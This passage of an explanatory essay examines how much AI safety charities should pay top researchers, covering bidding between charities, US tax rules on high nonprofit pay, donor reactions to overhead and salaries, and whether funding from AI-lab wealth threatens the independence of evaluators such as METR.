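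More money has arrived since then, including $40 million that Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). That is almost 130 times the $310,000 in the comparison, though a group that wants to stop AI companies altogether is unlikely to get a similar gift. Some advocacy charities are short of money too, because many large donors avoid controversial campaigns. A group's funding therefore probably depends more on what it does than on its legal form.

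A research charity can't simply spend a star researcher's salary on a lobbying campaign, but a donor asked to fund that salary could fund lobbying instead. The donor's comparison should therefore include lobbying, even if the charity's doesn't.

### When charities bid against each other

Suppose one donor funds charities A and B, and B pays a researcher $400,000 a year. A offers the researcher $700,000, B matches the offer, and the researcher stays. The donor now pays $300,000 more a year for the same research.

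Bidding can help if it moves someone to more valuable work. Suppose the researcher earns $400,000 a year at B, where their work is worth $1 million, and the work would be worth $1.5 million at A. If the researcher moves for $700,000, the donor pays $300,000 more and gets $500,000 more in value. If B's counteroffers push the salary up to $1 million, the donor pays $600,000 more for the same $500,000 and would be better off without the move. A still comes out ahead, because it pays $1 million for work worth $1.5 million.

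Competition between charities can also make higher pay look more effective than it is. Suppose a charity pays 20 employees $300,000 each, raises their salaries to $360,000 and attracts five more people at the new rate. The raises cost $1.2 million and the new salaries cost $1.8 million, so the charity spends $600,000 for each person it gains. But if three of the five came from other charities with the same donor, and those charities don't replace them, the donor saves $900,000 there. The donor then spends a net $2.1 million to gain two researchers, or more than $1 million each.

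If all five came from frontier labs, the cost would stay at $600,000 each. Donors who think faster AI progress is dangerous might count any delay at the labs as a further benefit. Before agreeing to a higher salary, a donor can ask where the recruits are likely to come from, to avoid paying for pointless bidding.

Some effective altruists defend competition on pay. They argue that if one charity loses staff to a rival that pays more, the rival's donors must value the work more. Holding down the rival's salaries would then be a hidden subsidy to the less effective charity, at the staff's expense. Others reply that this reasoning works in a market with many independent buyers, but a few funders dominate this one, so a high salary may only reflect what those funders like.

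The reply is persuasive in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of philanthropic funding. But a dominant funder can also keep pay too low, and an underpaid researcher without rival offers has little to bargain with.

### If money becomes plentiful

AI safety charities may soon have far more to spend. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company and its employees also plan to give. The values below come from Canelakes and are based on slightly different share prices.

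| Source of donations | Value | What could delay it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Founders can't sell some shares for up to a year, and the pledges aren't binding |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 | Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will pay out |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at about $95 | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
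| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion at about $95 | They depend on employees' gifts |

Much of this will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But even 1% of the founders' pledges would be $1.1 billion, several times what donors now give to AI safety in a year.

More money for AI safety would raise the maximum a nonprofit could justify paying a top researcher, as the growth of effective altruism once did. If new donors fund the best projects, and an extra dollar spent on other projects then does only a third as much good, the maximum in the original example rises from $5 million to $15 million.

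However, much of the new money could go to higher salaries. Suppose only 50 people can lead an AI safety research programme and every charity's budget doubles. The charities might pay the same 50 people twice as much. Each charity would be right to match its rivals' offers, but donors would get hardly any more research. To produce more, the charities would need to recruit people from labs and other fields, train new leaders or buy things that aren't scarce.

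The listing may also make some excellent researchers cheaper to hire. An Anthropic employee who already owns $20 million of shares doesn't need a high salary and might join a charity for $200,000. A colleague who would lose a large grant of shares by leaving early might want millions. Charities could approach researchers who are already wealthy before bidding for those who would lose shares by leaving.

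Promising anyone a long contract on the strength of these pledges would be risky. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' commitment at the last private share price. Less than a month later, the commitment was worth 40% more, and it could fall just as fast. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its own filing. When FTX collapsed in 2022, people who had left their jobs to start AI safety groups lost the money they were counting on. A charity that promises a star researcher $5 million a year for five years needs $25 million it can rely on, and it can't rely on a pledge to somebody else's foundation.

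Donors willing to fund any cause won't run out of good uses for money so quickly. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, could use the star's salary to give $1,000 each to almost 5,000 more of them. Coefficient Giving has increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly has spent months looking for what might stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle was that recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so it found investment for a supply chain that could provide many more phones at about $15 each. An AI safety charity could prepare by hiring and training managers before new money arrives, so that it can put the next $5 million into several research teams. Without that preparation, it may only be ready to spend the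 money on one enormous salary.

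## What the law and donors accept from a charity

US law lets a charity pay a researcher $5 million a year if similar employers pay that much for similar work. The charity would owe tax on most of the salary and would have to publish it, and some of its donors might then give less.

### What counts as reasonable pay

A US charity is exempt from income tax on condition that none of its earnings go to insiders, meaning people with control or influence over it. It also can't operate for anyone else's private benefit, except incidentally. Unreasonable pay can break both rules, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can then revoke the charity's exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026).

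Reasonable pay has no dollar limit. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions – Compensation* defines it as what a similar enterprise would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. Bonuses, severance and deferred pay count towards the total.

This test compares pay with the market price, and it leaves out most of what a charity should consider. If Meta pays $5 million for the same job, a charity can probably pay that much, even if the person would have come for $500,000 and the money would have done more good elsewhere. The test can also rule out pay that is well below the value of the work. If no employer would pay more than $1 million for a certain kind of safety research, a $5 million salary for it is probably unreasonable, even if the work is worth $100 million to the world.

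### Penalties for overpaying insiders

Losing its tax exemption could destroy a charity, which is a drastic penalty for one excessive salary. In 1996 Congress added a milder penalty, section 4958 of the tax code, which taxes the person who received too much.

Section 4958 covers anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, and their close family. Board members, chief executives and finance chiefs count automatically. Whether other well-paid staff count depends on the facts. eCFR's *Definition of disqualified person* gives two hospital examples that could apply to researchers. A highly paid radiologist who doesn't supervise other employees or manage a substantial part of the hospital isn't covered. The head of cardiology is covered, because the department brings in a substantial part of the hospital's income and its head decides how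 to spend the budget.

A star researcher who only does research resembles the radiologist, while one who also runs the charity's main research programme and decides who gets computing power resembles the cardiologist. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director in 2016, was probably closer to the cardiologist.

Suppose a charity pays its research director $5 million and the IRS decides that $3 million would have been reasonable. The penalties described in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions – Excise taxes* depend on the $2 million excess.

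| Who pays | Rate | Amount in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The research director | 25% of the excess | $500,000 |
| The research director, if they don't return the excess in time | another 200% of the excess | $4 million |
| Managers, such as board members, who knowingly approved it | 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 in total | $20,000 |

The charity itself pays nothing under section 4958, and the board risks very little. A candidate who would have influence over the charity therefore has more reason than the board to make sure the salary is defensible.

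A board can protect everyone by following three steps, which the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption* describes:

1. People with no conflict of interest approve the pay in advance.
2. They first get data on comparable pay and rely on it.
3. They record the decision and their reasons at the time.

The IRS must then presume the pay is reasonable unless it finds strong enough evidence against the data. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets boards use pay at companies as well as other nonprofits, independent surveys, and written offers to the same person from similar institutions. For a fixed salary, the IRS can generally use only evidence about the situation when the two sides signed the contract, so the salary doesn't become unreasonable if the researcher turns out to be mediocre.

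The comparisons have to be close. In one of the regulations' examples, a university sets its president's pay using a national survey in which the best-paid president earns seven times as much as the worst-paid. That survey isn't good enough because it doesn't separate large universities from small ones. A survey that sorts universities by size and region is acceptable.

A charity with 20 employees would have the same problem if it relied on news reports about Meta, which is a far larger employer and pays its star researchers mostly in stock. A written offer from a frontier lab to the same candidate for similar work would be much better evidence, although the IRS might dispute that the lab is a similar institution.

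Section 4958 doesn't apply to fixed pay in a first contract with someone who had no influence over the charity beforehand, according to the IRS's *Initial contract exception*. A charity that hires a star researcher from a frontier lab for a fixed $5 million a year can therefore avoid this penalty at first. The protection ends if the two sides renew the contract or change it materially, or on the earliest date when the charity could cancel without a substantial penalty.

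This favours long contracts that are hard to cancel, which are risky if AI might soon replace the researcher. A one-year contract protects the budget better, but the salary has to pass the ordinary test when the charity renews the contract, and by then the researcher may have enough influence to fall under section 4958. The general ban on private benefit applies throughout.

### The tax on pay above $1 million

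Even reasonable pay can be taxable. Under section 4960, which Congress created in 2017, a charity pays 21% of whatever it pays an employee above $1 million in a year. On a $5 million salary, the tax is

21% × ($5 million − $1 million) = $840,000.

The researcher therefore costs the charity $5.84 million, before any raises for colleagues. The tax would pay for two more researchers at $400,000 each. The charity can't avoid the tax by having a related organisation pay part of the salary, because that part generally counts too.

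For tax years that started before 2026, the tax applied to a charity's five highest-paid employees and to anyone who had been among them in an earlier year since 2017. A law passed in July 2025 extended it to every employee for later tax years. In its *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026), the IRS said it planned exceptions for some people, such as employees of a related company who do a small amount of work for the charity, but a full-time researcher wouldn't qualify.

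The change makes no difference to a charity with one very high salary, because that person would have been among the top five anyway. It matters when a charity pays many people highly. Suppose a charity pays a star $5 million and ten colleagues $1.5 million each. Under the old rule, it would have owed $1.26 million in tax, on the star and four of the colleagues. It now owes $1.89 million, on all 11.

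The tax also lowers the most a charity should offer. In the earlier example, a researcher was worth $5 million a year, and ten colleagues would each demand a raise of a tenth of the pay gap. The tax reduces the charity's maximum offer in that case from $2.7 million to about $2.54 million.

Frontier labs have a tax advantage over charities. Section 4960 resembles a rule that stops listed companies from deducting pay above $1 million from their taxable profits, but that rule covers only a small group of top people at each company. A lab can usually deduct everything it pays a researcher outside that group.

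A charity that signs a five-year contract takes some risk that Congress will make the rules stricter. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2017 Senate bill that would have taxed charities themselves for overpaying insiders and brought university sports coaches under section 4958. Congress didn't enact those parts.

A charity must also disclose the salary. The IRS requires it to list on Form 990 all current officers and board members, up to 20 key employees who earn more than $150,000, and the five best-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000. A researcher paid $5 million would be listed whatever their job title. US law therefore taxes very high pay and requires charities to disclose it, but forbids it only when it exceeds the pay for similar work elsewhere.

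### Donors don't like paying for overhead

Thomas and Bloom wrote in *Reporting Compensation on Form 990*, a 1996 text for the IRS, that executive pay was among the information the public most wanted from the form. They added that donors don't like to see their money go to someone who earns many times more than they do.

*Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* (Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy, 2014) describes the best-known experiment on this subject, which tested how donors respond to overhead, the money a charity spends on administration and fundraising. An educational charity sent fundraising letters to 40,000 people, split into four equal groups. One group's letter only asked for money, and the other three groups' letters each described a different use of $10,000 from a large donor.

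| What the letter offered | Share who gave | Amount they gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a request for money | 3.36% | $8,040 |
| A donor had already given $10,000 | 4.75% | $13,220 |
| A donor would match each gift, up to $10,000 in total | 4.41% | $12,210 |
| A donor had covered the overhead with $10,000 | 8.55% | $23,120 |

Matching doubles the effect of a gift, while covering the overhead adds only as much as the overhead would have taken. People who cared only about results should usually have preferred the match, yet almost twice as many gave when someone else had paid the overhead. In a laboratory experiment in the same paper, higher overhead reduced donations only when donors had to pay for it themselves, which suggests they didn't mind the charity having overhead as long as their own money went to the cause.

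Uri Gneezy described donors' feelings to KPBS this way: "I don't want to pay for the CEO's salary." A charity could respond by asking one rich supporter to fund its star researcher and telling everyone else that their gifts pay for other work. But if the rich supporter would have given the same amount anyway, the salary still leaves $5 million less for everything else. Small donors might feel better, but their gifts wouldn't achieve any more.

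A later study, *Factors impacting effective altruism*, found a similar preference, though for a better reason. It asked roughly 700 people to divide a donation between two charities that each spent half their money on administration. On average, they gave two-thirds to the one whose administrative costs another donor would cover. That donor would pay $100 for each $100 a participant gave, so choosing that charity really would get more money to children.

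Donors pay more attention to results when they can compare them. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, people who saw a single charity gave according to its overhead and ignored how much good it did. They gave an effective charity with high overhead 37% as much as other people gave an ineffective charity with low overhead. People who saw both charities side by side gave the effective one 50% more, although that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

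Research is a research charity's programme, so its researchers' salaries don't count as overhead. The charity could pay one researcher $5 million and still report very low overhead. Donors who check only the overhead ratio wouldn't notice the salary, and those who read the list of salaries would probably have nothing to compare the researcher's results with.

### What happens when high pay becomes public

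*The Impact of CEO Compensation on Nonprofit Donations* (Balsam and Harris, 2014) found that donors gave less after a charity disclosed high executive pay. Large, sophisticated donors seemed to look up the figures on Form 990, while smaller donors reacted to news reports.

Charities that pay a lot may differ from others in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate how donors react to the pay itself. Galle and Walker (2016), in *Donor Reaction to Salient Disclosures of Nonprofit Executive Pay*, reduced this problem by using the Chronicle of Higher Education's annual list of the ten best-paid private college presidents. The tenth and eleventh presidents may earn nearly the same, but only the tenth gets the publicity. Colleges on the list received up to $5 million less in donations on average in the first full financial year afterwards, even though they put more effort into fundraising.

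That loss comes from publicity as well as from the salary. A college in eleventh place pays almost as much as the one in tenth but largely avoids the loss. A small AI safety charity with a $5 million salary couldn't count on avoiding publicity, since newspapers wrote about OpenAI's 2016 salaries, the highest of which was $1.9 million. If such a charity raised $14 million a year and lost a tenth of it, the researcher would cost $7.24 million a year, including the $1.4 million in lost donations and the tax.

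These studies are about executives, and donors may be more willing to pay for someone who does the charity's actual work. In AI safety, a few large funders matter more than public opinion. A charity that depends on thousands of small gifts can't explain a high salary to each donor, but Coefficient Giving's staff can ask about it before they approve a grant, and a charity with a convincing answer might not lose any funding.

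How a board sets pay may matter as well as how much it pays. Generocity's *Boards pay nonprofit CEOs less when they're not in the room* reports that chief executives earned less than they would otherwise have expected after a law kept them out of discussions of their own pay. But they worked about 2% more and didn't leave any more often, and donations and grants rose by 4%. Boards also started to use independent reviews and compare pay with that of similar organisations, so donors may have been responding to better management. Even so, some of these executives had evidently been earning more than it took to keep them.

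### Is low pay a false economy?

Dan Pallotta, whose company organised long-distance charity bike rides and walks, made the most famous case against low charity pay in a 2013 talk, *The way we think about charity is dead wrong*. He complained that people accept someone earning $50 million from violent video games but call someone who earns $500,000 fighting malaria a parasite.

According to Pallotta, the typical graduate of Stanford's business school earned $400,000 at 38, while the head of a hunger charity earned $84,000 on average, so a graduate who ran the charity would give up $316,000 a year. A graduate who instead stayed in business and gave the charity $100,000 a year would save about $50,000 in tax, keep roughly $270,000 more than the charity's head earned, and probably get a seat on its board. Pallotta concluded that low pay drives talented people away from charities, and that donors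 should care about how much good a charity does, not how little it spends.

Pallotta's company drew criticism for spending about 40% of what its events raised on recruiting and looking after participants. A major sponsor left and ran breast cancer events itself, and Pallotta says the money they produced for research fell by 84%, or $60 million, in a year. Pallotta isn't a neutral witness, and the events may have suffered for other reasons, but the reported drop is far more than a charity could save by cutting anyone's salary.

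GuideStar, Charity Navigator and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, three organisations that inform donors about charities, wrote in a 2013 open letter that overhead is a poor measure of a charity's performance. But a donor can accept that and still doubt that higher salaries would improve performance.

Pallotta's comparison shows that the business graduate would lose money by running a hunger charity, but not that the graduate would run it better than its current head. If the graduate would do only $50,000 more good a year, the charity is better off with the graduate's $100,000 donation.

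Some charity leaders also accept lower pay because they care about the work. Temple University (2025) describes a study of nonprofits in US states that raised their minimum wages. Many coped with the higher labour costs partly because their chief executives took pay cuts. The cuts were larger where researchers expected the executive to believe more strongly in the cause. Raising pay to company levels would give up a contribution that these leaders were willing to make.

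Pallotta's argument is strongest for fundraisers, because anyone can count what they raise. If a fundraiser on $1 million brings in $10 million more than a colleague on $100,000, the higher salary is plainly worth paying. The good an AI safety researcher does is harder to measure, and donors who can't measure results look for other reasons to trust a charity.

### What a pay cut tells donors

Some donors to effective altruist charities treat low pay as a reason to give. One wrote that they were much more likely to donate if the staff accepted less than they could earn elsewhere, and gave the example of a fund manager who took no salary. Another reasoned that someone who could clearly earn more in another job has less reason to exaggerate how much good the charity does, but gave this only about 2% of the weight in their own decisions.

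A 2% weight seems sensible. A pay cut shows that a researcher believes in the work, but not whether the research is good. Honesty still has some value when a charity's results are hard to check.

Others think the pay employees give up should count as a donation. Suppose an AI safety charity has 35 employees who earn $400,000 each and could all earn $1 million at frontier labs. Donors pay $14 million a year, and the staff give up $21 million. On this view, the donors deserve only 40% of the credit for what the charity achieves, and giving them all of it makes the charity look cheaper than it is. It also rewards founders for underpaying themselves. Suppose a charity would spend $400,000 a year if it paid its two founders the market rate. If each founder takes $50,000 less, the charity's costs fall by a quarter and it looks a third more cost-effective, although it achieves no more.

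Donors can decide where to give without dividing up the credit. If the 35 people want to work at the charity and can't without funding, the donors' $14 million makes all of the work possible. The pay that staff give up matters to the decision if they would have done good with it. If they would have given away $10 million a year of their lab salaries, the charity costs the world $24 million, whereas giving up money they would have spent on themselves is mostly their own loss.

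Some people propose that charities pay market salaries and let employees choose how much to give back. This would make clear how much each employee was sacrificing, and those who couldn't afford to give anything back wouldn't have to. Critics reply that staff would feel pressure to donate, and that many would keep money they would never have asked for.

For the best-paid researchers, tax makes this proposal almost unworkable. Suppose a researcher is willing to live on $400,000, but the charity pays the market rate of $5 million and the researcher gives back the other $4.6 million. The charity owes $840,000 in tax under section 4960. The researcher can deduct cash gifts of up to 60% of their income in one year, or $3 million, and would owe more than $600,000 in federal income tax on the rest, which exceeds the $400,000 they kept. Accepting a salary of $400,000 instead avoids both problems,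 and the charity could still publish the offer the researcher turned down, with the researcher's consent.

Others in the movement think that underpaying staff wastes money. One person who had helped run a fund for AI safety complained that suspicion of self-dealing makes it hard to offer grantmakers competitive pay. The fund had to rely on people who worked a few hours a week, although assessing each of them took about as long as assessing a full-time employee would. If underpaying a grantmaker by $200,000 makes $40 million of grants 1% less effective, the charity loses $400,000 of value, twice what it saves.

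Some go further and say that safety groups should outbid the labs on salaries and perks, because luxury shows talented people that a job is prestigious. The best objection is that a huge payroll could change the organisation as well as who applies. Its leaders would need a lot of money every month, and they might see investors or customers as more reliable than donors. OpenAI became a company mainly to pay for computing power, but a large enough salary bill could put a charity under the same pressure.

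### The mood before FTX collapsed, and in 2026

The prospect of donations from Anthropic's staff has revived these arguments. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) compares the mood in May 2026 with the months before FTX collapsed in 2022, when, Rowe writes, getting funding "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA" (an effective altruist). About six months before the collapse, Rowe drafted but never published a warning that one bad news story could ruin effective altruism's reputation.

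By May 2026 Rowe was hearing about Anthropic's money every day. Rowe had received offers for jobs that paid "vastly more money than I need" but had no clear benefit to the world, and was leaving a job to start a charity instead. Rowe worried that the movement had stopped helping people make hard moral choices and begun tempting them away from those choices.

Rowe doesn't claim that the two situations are the same. Anthropic is a real business with real products, and Rowe doesn't suspect fraud. Rowe also admits that the essay is about feelings, and one person's discomfort can't show that salaries are too high. One reader pointed out that well-qualified people, probably thousands of them, still couldn't find jobs in the movement, which suggests that money wasn't easy to get. It could still have been easy for a few people if employers competed for them and rejected the rest.

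Another reader quoted Benjamin Todd's remark that frugality used to be a "hard-to-fake signal of altruism" but no longer works as one. When every job in a movement pays badly, outsiders have little reason to pretend to share its aims. Once some jobs pay well, donors need other ways to tell who is sincere, and a mistake costs them more.

Rowe suggested a salary that lets people raise a family and save for retirement, but conceded that this doesn't work when charities compete with the market, and that AI safety groups have to compete directly with the labs. A charity could pay most of its staff a salary like this and make an exception only when it can explain to donors why nobody else could do the job.

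### Can labs' wealth pay for checking labs?

Organisations that test AI companies' models have a more serious trust problem. METR's conclusions, for example, affect how the public and governments see companies such as Anthropic. If gifts from Anthropic's founders and employees come to pay for most AI safety work, the people who check Anthropic may depend on money that came from its success.

Critics compare this with a drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs. Even honest scientists may find it hard to announce that a drug doesn't work if their institute can't afford to lose the company's money. METR could face similar pressure without anyone at Anthropic threatening it. And if thousands of employees each give to groups they find sensible, groups that want binding limits on Anthropic may grow more slowly.

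One critic proposed ways to test whether AI companies are capturing the AI safety field. If the critics are right, gifts from Anthropic's wealth should make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. Over the same period, groups that recommend binding limits should grow more slowly than average, and METR's budget should grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic. The same critic counted METR's present independence as evidence against capture. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another, and some may deliberately fund the company's critics.

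METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. Refusing payment stops a company from buying a favourable report directly, but a ban on company money doesn't by itself cover gifts from the company's founders or staff, or from a foundation that holds its shares.

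A charity can also depend on a company for information as well as money. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up by October 2026 relied on evidence from inside the company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Even with more money, METR would have needed Anthropic's permission to see that evidence.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that an inspector's reports can depend heavily on who pays for them. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories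 then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the fee contributed. METR often works with companies that let it in voluntarily, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the new one.

High salaries could make individual evaluators more independent. Someone who earns $400,000 at METR and hopes for $1 million at Anthropic next year may hesitate to embarrass Anthropic. If METR paid $1 million, they would have much less reason to hesitate. But wanting a job in industry doesn't always make inspectors lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally been tougher than the regulator's other lawyers, perhaps because winning hard cases showed their skill. An AI evaluator might similarly impress a lab by finding a dangerous flaw that everyone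 else missed.

High salaries can have the opposite effect on the organisation. Suppose an evaluator has 35 employees and can raise $15 million a year from donors with no ties to AI companies.

| Who earns what | Annual payroll | Needed from other donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 35 earn $400,000 | $14 million | nothing |
| Five lead evaluators earn $1 million, the other 30 earn $400,000 | $17 million | $2 million |
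| All 35 earn $1 million | $35 million | $20 million |

If everyone earns $1 million and the extra money comes from people who got rich at the labs, each employee has less reason to want a lab job, but more than half of the payroll depends on the labs' success. Paying that much only to the five people who make the most sensitive judgements gives much of the benefit for a tenth of the outside money, but it may cause resentment among the other 30.

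Former lab employees who are rich enough to work for a modest salary can have a conflict of interest if they still own shares in the lab. The shares don't matter for most safety research. But if someone with $20 million of Anthropic shares joins an evaluator and writes a report that lowers the share price by 5%, they lose $1 million, two and a half times a $400,000 salary. An evaluator should ask such people to sell their shares or not work on Anthropic, and it may have to pay them more to make up for selling early.

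Donors who made their money at a lab can also reduce the conflict by selling shares and giving an evaluator ten years of funding at once, with no power to take it back. The evaluator then keeps the money even if the share price falls or it publishes a critical report. If the donors spread the same sum over yearly payments, its staff would have to wonder before each report whether the next payment would come.
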